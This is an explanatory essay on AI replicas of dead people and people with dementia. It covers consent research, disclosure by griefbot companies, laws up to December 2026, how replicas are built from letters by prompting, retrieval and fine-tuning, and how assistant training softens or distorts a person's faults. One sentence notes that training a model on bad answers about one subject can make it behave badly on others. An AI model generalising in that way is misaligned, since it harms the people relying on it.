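Researchers studied this question in an online experiment with 222 American adults in August 2023. Participants read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a virtual android from the texts, recordings and images she left. Participants rated how acceptable this would be on a five-point scale, first with Catherine's wishes unknown and then assuming her parents agreed. Finally, a randomly chosen half read that she had agreed to this while alive, and the other half read that she had refused.

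| What participants knew | Acceptable (%) | Neutral (%) | Unacceptable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her wishes were unknown | 11.3 | 12.2 | 76.6 |
| Her wishes were unknown, but her parents agreed | 27.0 | 16.2 | 56.8 |
| She had agreed | 57.9 | 16.7 | 25.4 |
| She had refused | 2.8 | 8.3 | 88.9 |

After adjusting for differences between participants, ratings were 2.1 points higher when Catherine had agreed than when she had refused. The difference was largest, at 2.6 points, among people who had initially rejected the idea. When asked to imagine themselves as Catherine, 58.6 per cent of participants said they would have refused and 27.9 per cent said they would have agreed.

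These answers bear on the choice of a default rule for people who leave no instructions. An opt-in rule forbids a replica unless the person agreed, and an opt-out rule allows one unless the person refused. The experiment's author compared them with a simple model. Let *b* be what a person gains or loses from being simulated, *f* the average gain to a relative, and *e* the trouble of putting one's wishes on record. People for whom *b* lies between −*e* and *e* will not bother, so the default decides for them. The advantage of opt-in over opt-out is then

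−(the sum of *b* + *f* over the people who do not bother) + *e* × (the number who would record a refusal − the number who would record an agreement).

The second part favours opt-in if more people would take the trouble to refuse than to agree, and the survey suggests that they would. The first part depends on *f*, which nobody measured. If mourners gain a lot from replicas of people who were nearly indifferent to having one, an opt-out rule could do better. The author answered that relatives who would gain that much could compensate the person for agreeing, but they can do that only if they raise the matter before the person dies.

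The evidence for opt-in is only suggestive. The story was about friends, who have a weaker claim than a widow, and an android, which may seem stranger than a text chat. Participants did not consider whether Catherine should appear with her faults. Recently bereaved people may also see this differently. In a separate online survey of 1,000 people in February 2025, the recently bereaved were significantly more willing than others to accept AI recreations of ancestors and historical figures.

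Under an opt-in rule, Henry's family could not make a replica at all. The legal scholar Edina Harbinja and colleagues have proposed an enforceable "do not bot me" clause, which would put the burden on people who object. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban on replicas of relatives and friends is unworkable, partly because companies could hardly verify a dead person's consent. They would have the service ask the family questions as it builds the replica, such as whether anyone had talked with Henry about how he wanted to be remembered. A determined grandson can skip the question, but it may also prompt him to call an aunt who remembers what Henry said. If the family goes ahead, it should at least make clear that the relatives made the decision and Henry did not. Participants in the Catherine experiment regarded relatives' consent as a poor substitute for the person's own.

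### What companies disclose about authority

A family that uses a company will usually learn little about these matters before uploading the letters. Shi and DiFranzo examined 93 systems, using only material available without an account, such as home pages, terms, privacy policies, price lists and app-store entries. Of these, 53 concerned dead people (29 afterlife services and 24 static memorials) and 17 concerned pets. The other 23 were persona platforms and tools for imitating a voice or likeness, which people could later use to represent the dead. Shi and DiFranzo called information "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or too generic for a reader to reconstruct the procedure.

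| Thin public information about | All (93) | Human (53) | Pet (17) | Persona and imitation tools (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to the replica or had authority over it | 82 | 51 | 17 | 14 |
| How to object and what happens next | 82 | 49 | 15 | 18 |
| How to delete or export the material | 77 | 45 | 12 | 20 |
| Sources of what the replica says | 44 | 19 | 6 | 19 |

Making a replica was much easier than objecting to one. Fifty-three systems relied on the uploader's word about the represented person, and only 14 prominently featured people recording themselves or creating their own replicas before death. For complaints, 52 systems offered a generic report form, 12 gave only an email address, and 18 had no visible option. Eleven described a clearer procedure for handling impersonation or takedown requests. Only 15 offered a clear way to export the material, so people who leave some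 services may lose the recordings.

The figure of 82 for consent needs some care, because only 65 systems were thin on checks of the represented person's identity or participation. The total rose to 82 because Shi and DiFranzo also counted whether companies explained what happens when relatives or carers disagree. The 82 systems include all 24 static memorials, which do not produce new speech in anyone's name.

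One person did most of the coding. The searches were mainly in English, so the results can't be applied to the Chinese market. Leaving out 20 systems with poor evidence hardly changed the proportions, and consent was still thin in 64 of the remaining 73. Shi and DiFranzo opened no accounts and filed no test complaints, so they may have missed good procedures that some companies do not publish. But Henry's niece, who has no account, would have only the public pages to rely on.

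Shi and DiFranzo conclude that permission at the start is not enough, because a replica's model, owner and audience change. They propose "relational authority", which would begin with a record of who made the replica, by what right, and whether the represented person took part. During use, the interface would distinguish recorded words, retrieved passages and new sentences that the model inferred. An objection would lead to a review and possibly a pause, and users could choose separately to export, transfer, pause or delete the replica. Nobody has yet tested whether families would use all this. The record for a softened replica would also need to state which faults the builder removed and who asked for their removal. Otherwise a grandson who inherits the replica in ten years could not tell whether Henry or an aunt had asked for the changes.

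### Replicas made without permission

In March 2024, videos of several dead Chinese celebrities circulated on short-video platforms. In one, a synthetic version of the singer and actor Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. Shi and DiFranzo cite a Red Star News report in which his father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. Later reports claimed that the content had been taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not verify this across the platforms. A Legal Daily investigation linked such videos to a commercial market that included paid courses in making them.

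The father objected even though the video was a friendly greeting to fans. A replica can be benevolent in everything it says and still distress the people closest to the person it imitates. A prominent AI label would not have met his objection, because viewers would have learned that the video was artificial but not who had permitted it.

A maker who copies a living person has less excuse for not getting consent, because that person can be asked. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* describes how Ricky Ma built a humanoid robot resembling the actress Scarlett Johansson in 2016, and how OpenAI asked for her consent in 2024 to clone her voice for ChatGPT. The paper leaves open whether people also need permission to make a private copy, for instance of an ex-partner. A private copy harms the person's reputation less than a public one, but it can still use intimate messages that the ex-partner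 sent in confidence, and only the ex-partner is in a position to object.

With experts, mistakes are the greater danger. Suppose an admirer feeds a living doctor's books and lectures to a model and offers its advice to the public as hers. A replica faithful to a 2015 lecture may recommend a treatment she has since abandoned. If the admirer makes it more cautious, patients will credit her with warnings she never gave. Only the doctor can say what she now thinks, and she may have to answer to patients who followed advice she never saw. By publishing her lectures, she let people read and criticise them, but not issue new advice under her name. Brooke makes a similar argument about research that clones people from public posts. Brooke regards a digital identity as an extension of the self and would require the same approval as for other research on human participants, although scientists who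 do this work often assume that anonymised data needs no ethical review.

### Which version of a person with dementia counts

Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, consider the imitation of a living person who may no longer be able to consent. Their hypothetical PremorbidBot would imitate someone with dementia as they were before the illness, for relatives who are grieving for that person while still caring for them. Manevich and Haber know of no documented attempt to build one, but they do not rule out that families are already improvising their own versions.

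Such a replica makes it hard to say what counts as softening. Suppose frontotemporal dementia has made a kind man cruel. A replica built from his old letters would be gentler than he is now, but faithful to the man who wrote them. If the illness had instead made a harsh woman placid, an accurate PremorbidBot would bring back the harshness her family no longer lives with. In both cases, someone has to decide which period of the person's life the replica should match. The studies of moral change and identity suggest that many relatives will regard the earlier man as the real one, but it is the living patient who can be neglected or frightened.

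Consent is difficult for both the patient and the carer. The patient may have signed a "digital will" years ago without foreseeing what the technology would do, and may now be unable to confirm or withdraw it. The carer may agree while exhausted and distressed. Manevich and Haber also worry that a carer might act on the replica's words, such as a simulated request to "end suffering", and so put the former self's voice above the present person's needs. However, they suggest that the replica could help carers understand someone who has gradually lost the ability to communicate through illness.

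They offer five conditions under the acronym ALIVE and regard all five as necessary:

- Autonomy and consent: the patient or a valid surrogate agrees, the carer agrees too, and someone reassesses both agreements periodically.
- Living presence: the design puts contact with the living person ahead of contact with the replica.
- Intended benefit: both people demonstrably gain.
- Vigilance against harm: someone watches for dependence, distortion of the patient's identity and withdrawal from the patient, and suspends use if they appear.
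- Equity and accountability: access is fair, and the patient or guardian owns the data.

Manevich and Haber present the framework as a starting point, and its requirement of benefit is hard to meet. No trial has taken place, and they expect any benefit to the patient to come mostly indirectly, from the carer being calmer. Until there is evidence, they would treat use as experimental and have professionals supervise it.

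The framework does not settle whether the patient's earlier or present self has authority, but authority can be divided according to the replica's purpose. A replica meant for remembering someone should represent the earlier self, and earlier consent can authorise it. That consent should not override the patient's distress today. If a woman becomes upset when she hears her younger voice from her daughter's telephone, the daughter should turn it off, even if her mother agreed to the replica in writing.

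### The law in December 2026

California has some of the most specific rules. It enacted AB 1836 on 17 September 2024, according to *California AB 1836* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The law firm Davis+Gilbert explains that since 1 January 2025, anyone has needed permission to make or distribute expressive films, videos or sound recordings that digitally recreate the voice or appearance of a "deceased personality". The law allows some exceptions. Another firm, Perkins Coie, notes that the consent comes from the estate or from surviving relatives who hold the rights, and that a violator owes $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. The rights expire 70 years after death.

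This would do little for Henry. The statute defines a deceased personality as someone whose name, voice or likeness has commercial value, and a text chatbot is neither a film nor a sound recording. Even for a film star, the statute leaves the decision to the heirs, who may be the ones who want a more flattering version.

AB 2602, which took effect on the same day, protects living performers by restricting contract clauses that let a digital replica do work they would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause can be unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the negotiations. Another California bill, SB 1111, would add digital replicas to living people's existing right over their voice and likeness, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

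New York has restricted digital replicas of dead performers since 2021. Governor Kathy Hochul signed another bill, S8391, in December 2025. It requires consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses and, according to the legislative database LegiPlex, amends the definitions of "deceased performer", "deceased personality" and "digital replica". The federal NO FAKES bill, as introduced in April 2025, would give individuals a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and that right could pass to their heirs. Bills on chatbots in general are far more common, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 introduced in the states this year.

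Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to let people object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice, and to continue that protection for fifty years after death. China has regulated synthetic media, including digital humans, since its deep-synthesis provisions of 2022, and in 2025 it specified how providers must mark AI-generated content. Its rules on human-like AI services, which led Doubao to withdraw custom characters in July 2026, target emotional dependence. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to disclose deepfakes. The EU's GDPR gives living people rights to see and delete their personal data. These rights may help Henry's correspondents if a company holds their messages, but the regulation leaves the data of the dead to national law.

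These provisions regulate permission, labelling or dependence. None deals with softening, so a secretly improved Henry could satisfy all of them. Depending on the advertising, consumer law might apply to a company that promised customers "exactly the man you knew" and then quietly removed his opinions. AI companies' own rules don't cover softening either. OpenAI's 2023 policy, for example, asked for either consent or a label such as "simulated". For now, a person who cares how a replica portrays him has to put his wishes in writing himself.

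### A consent schedule for Henry

Henry could have completed the schedule below with his daughter and a builder after reading the sample replies. The answers are invented, and another man might give the opposite answer to half of the items. A family without such a document can use the items as questions, search the person's letters for evidence of what he or she wanted, and choose the more cautious answer if it finds none.

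| Item | Henry's instruction |
|---|---|
| Being simulated | Yes, in text and a synthetic voice. No video and no robot. |
| Version | Henry as he was between 60 and 75, before his last illness. |
| Material | His letters and messages to the family. Nothing from his wife's letters. Other people's confidences only if they agree. |
| Users | Adult relatives who ask for access, after a warning about his temper. No invitations or reminders. |
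| Temper | Keep it for adults who choose it. Never use it on his niece. |
| Views on immigrants | The replica may state that he held harsh opinions. It may not repeat them or claim that he changed his mind. |
| Medical advice | None in his voice. It may mention that he distrusted doctors. |
| Improvement | The builder may leave things out if users know. No invented apologies, praise or forgiveness. |
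| Subjects he never discussed | The replica may guess if it marks the answer as a guess. |
| Decisions | It may not settle family disputes or speak for him on anyone's care or money. |
| Advertising and public use | None. |
| Control | His daughter, and after her his eldest grandson, if he accepts. Either may refuse or stop. |
| New models | His daughter compares new answers with the sample replies he approved before the family uses the replica again. |
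| Objections | Any relative or correspondent may ask for a review. The builder blocks the disputed material until his daughter has decided and given her reasons. |
| Changing his mind | He may withdraw at any time. If he develops dementia, visible distress counts as withdrawal. |
| Ending | Ten years after his death at the latest. The family keeps the letters, and the company deletes the replica and its copies of the record. |

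## Selecting the material and building the replica

A consent schedule lists which of Henry's papers may go into the replica. The builder must then work out what those papers show about him, fill the worst gaps and choose how a language model will use the result. Any of these steps can remove or magnify one of Henry's faults, even when nobody means to change him.

### What each kind of record shows and hides

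Henry's messages preserve his own wording and his temper, but they show only how he wrote to particular people. *Value Faces* (2026) reviews theories of why people present themselves differently to different listeners. The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to a performance in which people put on a different "front" for each audience. Later theorists added that speakers make their style more or less like a listener's, depending on the relationship they want, and that people can edit themselves more in writing than in speech. Henry may have been patient with his granddaughter and savage with his brother, and sincere with both. A replica that blends the two might be mildly irritable with everyone, which he never was. *REALTALK* (2025), a study of three weeks of real chats, found that models were better at imitating people who came across much the same in two different conversations.

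A few correspondents can supply most of the text. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a replica of its lead author, who collected 434,085 messages from 4,637 of his conversations. The median conversation had five messages and the longest had 10,004. If Henry's archive is similar, the replica will mostly learn how he wrote to two or three people.

Builders also clean messages before using them, and ordinary cleaning can change the character the replica imitates. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built replicas of a volunteer from ten years of private messages, after removing repetitive replies that carried little information. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, removed repetitive phrases, one-sided exchanges and very long messages. These are sensible ways to get a model that converses well, but applied to Henry's messages,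 they might delete both his habitual "Rubbish." and his two-page tirades.

Interviews cover subjects that people seldom write to their relatives about, but the speaker knows they are being recorded. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives, health, money and politics. The participants also took a long survey. In a 2026 revision, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and check whether each contained the person's answers to 150 survey questions.

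| Kind of question | Interview states the answer (%) | States or implies it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 questions | 10.5 | 41.4 |
| Facts and behaviour | 32 | 70 |
| Self-description | 16 | 72 |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2 | 26 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1 | 24 |

Even a two-hour interview therefore contains little about the subjects that would reveal a person's prejudices. For public figures, *InterviewSim* (2026) uses existing public interviews, but a politician who is rude to his staff is unlikely to behave that way on television.

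Questionnaires can include direct questions about attitudes. Park and colleagues found that replicas built from survey answers did better on the attitude sections of the test, while those built from interviews did better on background, work and religion. But a ticked box doesn't show how Henry would have worded his answer, and he might have ticked the respectable answer instead of his own.

Relatives' recollections may be the only source for what he said at dinner. But these relatives loved or feared him, and the true-self studies suggest that many will explain his faults away. A builder can reduce this problem by asking for incidents instead of adjectives. "At Christmas in 2009 he told the neighbour to go home" is more useful than "he was a bit old-fashioned". The builder should also ask the niece and the daughter separately.

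Combining the material involves further choices. In NYU's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine*, Julia Stoyanovich, director of the university's Center for Responsible AI, calls merging data from several sources "very arbitrary" and says that repeating the process the next day might give an entirely different result. She also recommends separate versions of the replica for different users, with no information leaking between them. This requires the builder to store the date, writer and recipient with every passage.

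### Curation at StoryFile

Staff at StoryFile, whose replicas play filmed answers, have debated how much a builder may shape the record. In 2023 the company described its work as letting people represent themselves in their own words. That year, Robertson spent a week at its Los Angeles headquarters, where she interviewed thirteen employees and recorded a replica of herself (*The Myths and Mess of Conversational Video AI*, 2026).

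StoryFile did not edit the answers, but it did direct how people recorded them. It asked them to record stock greetings, goodbyes and listening nods, to look into the camera and to wear similar clothes at each session. Engineers then smoothed the cuts between clips. Robertson rehearsed her stories and felt that she was curating a future version of herself. When she later talked to the replica, she recognised her own voice and gestures, but some answers seemed forced. One of the company's technologists called the result "more of a time capsule" than a fixed person. If Henry had recorded a replica on a good day, it would always have shown him in a good mood.

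To build a replica of Sam Walton, Walmart's late founder, the staff worked with his family, his estate and archivists. Together they reviewed 12,000 hours of footage, chose how old he should look and assembled a script from his speeches, writings and personal documents. An actor performed the script, and engineers overlaid Walton's face and voice. People decided what to leave out, but Robertson doesn't say which traits they omitted. A Walmart official said that people who had known Walton grew tearful at the realism. Their reaction suggests that the replica captured his face and manner, but it doesn't show whether the script left out his worst side.

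The staff also disagreed about how much they could synthesise. After filming a Holocaust survivor in English and German, they discussed generating a Spanish version by altering the lip movements. Some suggested synthesising only greetings and other filler, to leave more recording time for stories. One employee asked, "how can you label what's authentic and what's not?"

A family with a box of letters makes the same kinds of choices, even without a studio. The person who scans the letters decides which are too dull, private or unkind to include. A builder can ask that person to list what they left out and why, so that a later user can tell whether Henry had no opinion on a subject or the letters about it weren't scanned.

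### How a model fills the gaps

When the record doesn't cover a question, a model tends to answer as people similar to Henry would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The personal answers barely improved average accuracy, which was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.746 when the model had only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and religion.

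Park and colleagues got better results with a newer model. Their replicas built from demographics agreed with a simulation that had no information about the person 75 per cent of the time, and with the person 61 per cent of the time. Those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from the interviews and surveys covering subjects closer to the test questions than the material Peng's team used. A replica of Henry should likewise be less generic on fishing and family quarrels, which fill his letters, than on subjects he never raised.

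Typical answers also leave out extremes. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulations based on demographics clustered around the average answer. Adding about 175 survey answers per person brought the spread of answers an average of 29 per cent closer to the real spread, but some clustering remained.

This can change a person's faults in either direction. The model may drop Henry's prejudice against a group that most men of his age and background tolerate, or give him a prejudice he never had on a subject where he was unusually tolerant. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside* that the parts of a person that are easy to copy are the ones shared with others of the same type. By Brunet's standard, a long-lived replica should match the range of things the person might have said in each situation, in the right proportions. A replica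 of Henry would fail this test if it insulted immigrants in every conversation or in none.

### Persona prompts

Persona prompts and retrieval change the text that the model continues, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

A persona prompt for Henry might contain a description of him, some facts about his life and a few of his messages. Nothing is trained, so the family can read the whole prompt and change a line in a minute. Prompts can be longer now than when Joshua Barbeau wrote his, which was one paragraph. Peng and colleagues used prompts of about 128,000 characters.

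Short descriptions convey little about a person's opinions. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues wrote a brief paragraph about themselves, and replicas built from these paragraphs correctly predicted 59.7 per cent of their survey answers. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have matched 59.3 per cent.

A frequent fault is easy to put in a prompt, but the word "short-tempered" doesn't specify how the person sounds when he loses his temper. Real examples help, and Shi and colleagues included a hand-picked chat of 15 to 38 messages. A rare fault is harder to get right. If the builder leaves out Henry's views on immigrants, the model is unlikely to express them. If the builder includes them, they are in the prompt for every conversation, even one about fishing, and the model may bring them up too often. Adding "only about twice a year" doesn't solve the problem, because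 a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of how often it has brought them up. When nobody wrote down Henry's opinion on a subject, the model's answer is a guess based on the description and on people like him.

### Retrieval

Retrieval starts with the whole record. Software splits it into passages, or chunks, and a second model turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks something, the software makes an embedding of the question or of the recent conversation and compares it with those of the passages. A common measure is the cosine similarity between the question's list *q* and the passage's list *d*:

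similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The highest-scoring passages then go into the prompt.

Retrieval settings affect how a replica reproduces a person's faults. Guo and colleagues retrieved up to five passages, required a similarity of at least 0.35, and dropped near-duplicates using a threshold of 0.92. If Henry made the same complaint forty times in nearly the same words, such a system would give the model only one instance.

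Retrieval is the most promising method for a rare fault. It can bring up one letter about immigrants when somebody mentions the new neighbours and leave it out otherwise, though it can still miss the letter if Henry used a nickname for the group. A frequent fault of manner, such as Henry's temper, is harder to handle, because searches match passages by subject. A question about the garden brings up passages about the garden, angry or not. If Henry never recorded an opinion on a topic, the search may return the nearest thing it can find, such as a complaint about buses in answer to a question about electric cars, and the model may infer too much from it. Setting a minimum similarity reduces that risk.

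Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval often returned disjointed or outdated memories. They had a model summarise each conversation, combine related summaries, and then write general descriptions of recurring patterns. During a chat, another model read these descriptions, opened the summaries behind the relevant ones, and passed on up to seven memories. This could help capture Henry's temper, since "loses patience when contradicted" can appear as a pattern even though no single search would find it. But summaries also soften the material, and a model may reduce a vicious letter to "disagreed with his brother about immigration", so the builder should keep the original attached.

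### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning turns the record into thousands of small exercises. Shi and colleagues took each conversation up to a certain point as the input and the person's real next message as the target. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ the words of the real reply, and θ the model's weights. Training changes θ to reduce the loss

*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; θ)

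where the sum runs over all the words in the reply. The term *p* is the probability the model gave to the word the person actually used next. (Models really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose the niece wrote that Henry had the date wrong, and he answered "Nonsense." If the model gave that word a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.3, it adds only 1.2. Over many examples, the model shifts from the replies a polite assistant would give towards those Henry gave.

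Both teams trained adapters instead of changing all the weights. Their method, LoRA, leaves each large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA* (usually with a fixed scaling factor). A table of 4,000 by 4,000 contains 16 million numbers. If *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows, as in Guo and colleagues' setup, the adapter adds only 32,000. Guo and colleagues chose an adapter because training all the weights made the model substantially worse. Shi and colleagues thought an adapter better preserved the model's general ability to converse, and spent less than five dollars on computing.

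Fine-tuning teaches a model a person's frequent faults best. Suppose a fifth of Henry's 30,000 messages are sharp and only 30 show contempt for immigrants. The 6,000 sharp messages push the model towards sharpness, but the 30 contemptuous ones make up a thousandth of the training material. A model could fail to learn them with little effect on the total loss, and an adapter with few weights has little capacity for exceptions. Repeating them during training would make the model learn them, but it might then express contempt too often.

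If Henry never wrote down his opinion on a subject, the training data has no example of it. The answer comes from the general model but sounds like him, so the family can't tell from the style that the opinion may not be his. Fine-tuning also makes material harder to remove. If Henry's brother withdraws his letters, the developers can delete those passages from a retrieval system, but they have to retrain an adapter that was trained on them.

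Builders often combine the methods. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the volunteer's style came mostly from fine-tuning and his opinions mostly from retrieval. Adding messages more than about eight years old did not make the replica's replies any closer to his recent ones. A family that wants a replica of Henry as he was at 65 should therefore decide which years of material to use before deciding how much to include.

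### Inside the Personal Imitation Game system

In the Personal Imitation Game, someone who knows a person chats with two hidden partners and has to say which one is that person. To play it, Wellyanto and colleagues built a replica of the lead author, using prompting and retrieval but no fine-tuning.

He began by downloading his messages from six platforms, covering 2013 to 2024. The archive held conversations with 2,949 friends, family members, colleagues and dates, though the dating apps supplied only his own messages. He replaced names with codes and removed links, media and sensitive conversations by hand, which meant rereading exchanges with former partners and with friends who had died. This protected other people's privacy, but such filtering may also remove a person's worst quarrels.

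Then he described himself in three documents. He took a 120-question personality test, and the team converted the scores into phrases such as "a bit unassertive". He compiled a profile of his writing habits, covering vocabulary, sentence structure, typing errors and emojis. He also spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography. Henry's family would have to prepare all three for him. The personality test includes a score for anger, and his daughter and niece might rate him very differently on it.

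The team split the archive into chunks of 500 tokens. Each time a message arrived in the game, the software used the current chat as a search query and retrieved the 50 most similar chunks. It then assembled a prompt of about 31,000 tokens for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Part of the prompt | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,500 |
| State of the game and the chat so far | 130 |
| Personality scores | 400 |
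| Profile of writing habits | 600 |
| Autobiography | 3,300 |
| Retrieved messages | 25,000 |

The instructions prohibited the model from behaving like an assistant, repeating itself, straying from the topic or inventing facts that were not in the autobiography or messages. Some of these rules can hide faults, such as Henry's habit of repeating himself and changing the subject when he was losing an argument. The researchers suspect that the rule about staying on topic contributed to the lack of disagreement that the author's friends noticed. A reply took about 25 seconds, including simulated typing at 40 words a minute, and each call to the model cost 3.9 cents.

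The search selected chunks by their similarity to the chat, regardless of who the replica was talking to, so a message to a date could shape a reply to a colleague. For Henry, a builder could restrict the search to letters he wrote to the person now using the replica, or to someone in a similar position. His granddaughter would then get the tone he used with her, and his brother's confidences would stay out of her prompt. The team chose the size and number of chunks without testing alternatives, so a family has no reason to copy them exactly.

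### Marking answers as quoted, inferred or invented

The replica had to hide its sources in the game, but a family has reason to want them visible, as Shi and DiFranzo proposed. A builder could mark each reply with the labels Park and colleagues used to analyse their interviews: stated, implied or neither, with a supporting passage for the first two.

After the model drafts a reply, ordinary software can compare it with the letters and mark any exact match as quoted. A second call to a model then checks each remaining sentence against the retrieved passages and labels it "inferred" if a passage supports it or "invented" if none does. The user can open the passage that supports an inferred sentence. The letters in these examples are made up.

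| Question | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What did you think of the bypass? | "A monument to men who can't read a map." | Quoted: letter to his brother, March 1998 |
| Did you vote in 2016? | "Of course I did." | Inferred: told his daughter in 2011 that he had never missed an election |
| Would you have bought an electric car? | "Not until they build one that starts in January." | Invented: no letter mentions them |

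The third reply may sound the most like Henry. Labels matter most for such replies, because the user can't tell from a convincing style whether he held the opinion.

"Inferred" covers both strong and weak reasoning. In the interviews, one participant mentioned usually voting in every election, which makes a vote in 2016 nearly certain. Another described herself as very liberal, but inferring her view on the death penalty from that is closer to stereotyping. Showing the family the passage behind an inference lets them judge how strong it is. Suppose someone asks whether Henry regretted shouting at his niece, and the only apology in the letters is to his wife. The replica could show that letter and say that nothing in the record mentions the niece, but it should not infer that he apologized to her too.

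A quotation can mislead too. Henry may have been joking, or may have changed his mind the following week, and a line he wrote to his brother was not meant for a grandchild. The label should include the date and recipient. Deliberate omissions need a separate notice, because labels cover only the letters the family scanned.

On moral subjects, many replies would carry the label "invented". If Henry's record resembled the two-hour interviews, it would state or imply his answer to only about a quarter of questions about social and moral attitudes, so a grandson who asked what Henry thought about a moral question would usually get a guess. Those guesses would still have some value. On survey questions that the interviews neither answered nor clearly implied, replicas built from interviews were 5 percentage points more accurate than those built from demographics.

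## How training softens or exaggerates a person's faults

When Henry's letters give no answer, his replica's reply comes from the general model, which companies have trained to be agreeable. This training will often make the replica kinder than Henry, but unevenly. Experiments since 2025 have found that training a model on bad answers about one subject can make it behave badly on others. A builder who relies on the general model to fill the gaps therefore can't be sure that the replica will be faithful or benevolent.

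### The pull towards politeness

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during general training, and that assistant training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a replica of Henry is a second character added on top of the Assistant, which has been trained much more heavily.

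For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for its default Assistant behaviour. This gave them a direction for measuring how Assistant-like the model is at any moment. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the traits closest to the default included patient, diplomatic and generous, while the most distant included petty, sarcastic and flippant. Henry's bad side is therefore among the traits furthest from the default.

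The same softening appears in groups of simulated people. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reports that simulated arguments on social media often drift towards consensus where real ones stay heated, and attributes this mainly to assistant training. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares the effect to social desirability bias, people's tendency to present themselves as better than they are, though its evidence is only correlational. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that simulated people changed their answers more readily than real people after seeing what others thought. Henry was cutting to anyone who contradicted him, so a replica that thanked his niece for correcting him would misrepresent him.

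### How well models play bad people

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured the effect on fictional characters. They took 800 characters from 325 scenes, 200 at each of four moral levels, and told 18 models and model variants to portray them as an expert actor would. Each prompt contained a profile of the character and the opening situation. AI raters then listed every departure from the character's traits and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

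*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *M* is the largest single one, and *T* is the number of turns the character spoke, which offsets the extra chances for error in a long dialogue.

| Moral level | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | Virtuous and altruistic | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
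| Egoists | Put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains | Set out to harm others | 2.62 |

The models' performance dropped most between well-meaning characters and selfish ones. Henry, who was affectionate and bad-tempered, would probably count as flawed but good, and the models did almost as well with such characters as with saints. Within that group, impulsive and arrogant characters had an average penalty of 3.02, lower than the 3.31 for kind ones. A persona prompt may therefore reproduce Henry's temper fairly well.

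The models were worst at portraying dishonesty and calculation. Among villains, hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) characters had the highest penalties, while Francis Begbie, the violent and irritable thug in *Trainspotting*, had a penalty of only 1.29. The models could also fail by making a character more openly hostile instead of nicer. Claude Opus 4.1 turned a scene in which two schemers try to outwit each other into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. If Henry's cruelty was quiet and well aimed, his replica might bluster instead, and his niece would not recognise him or what he did to her.

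Choosing a better general model did not solve this. GLM-4.6 played villains best but ranked only tenth for general conversation, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning on tied for first in conversation but ranked fourteenth at playing villains. Letting models reason before answering barely changed the villain score, which was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

These results are a limited guide to replicas. The raters were language models, the characters came from novels, and the models playing them worked from a short profile, whereas a replica would have thousands of messages. The models also date from 2025.

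*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied outdated beliefs rather than unkindness. The researchers had models play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five general types from the same periods. With a persona prompt, Llama 3.3 70B always gave the character's identity when asked, but an AI judge rated its answers to open questions only 59 out of 100 for being in character. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice raised the rating to 87.

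The researchers then made the fine-tuned model assert something false that the character had believed, and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the claim 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the character's true beliefs. It often backed down while still speaking as the character. A replica of Henry might tell his niece to stop taking her pills, then withdraw the advice as soon as she mentioned her doctor. The replica would be safer than Henry but quite unlike him. Its tendency to back down would also be an unreliable safeguard, because a trusting relative might not object, and more thorough character training raised the rate at which the model stood by false claims to 62 per cent.

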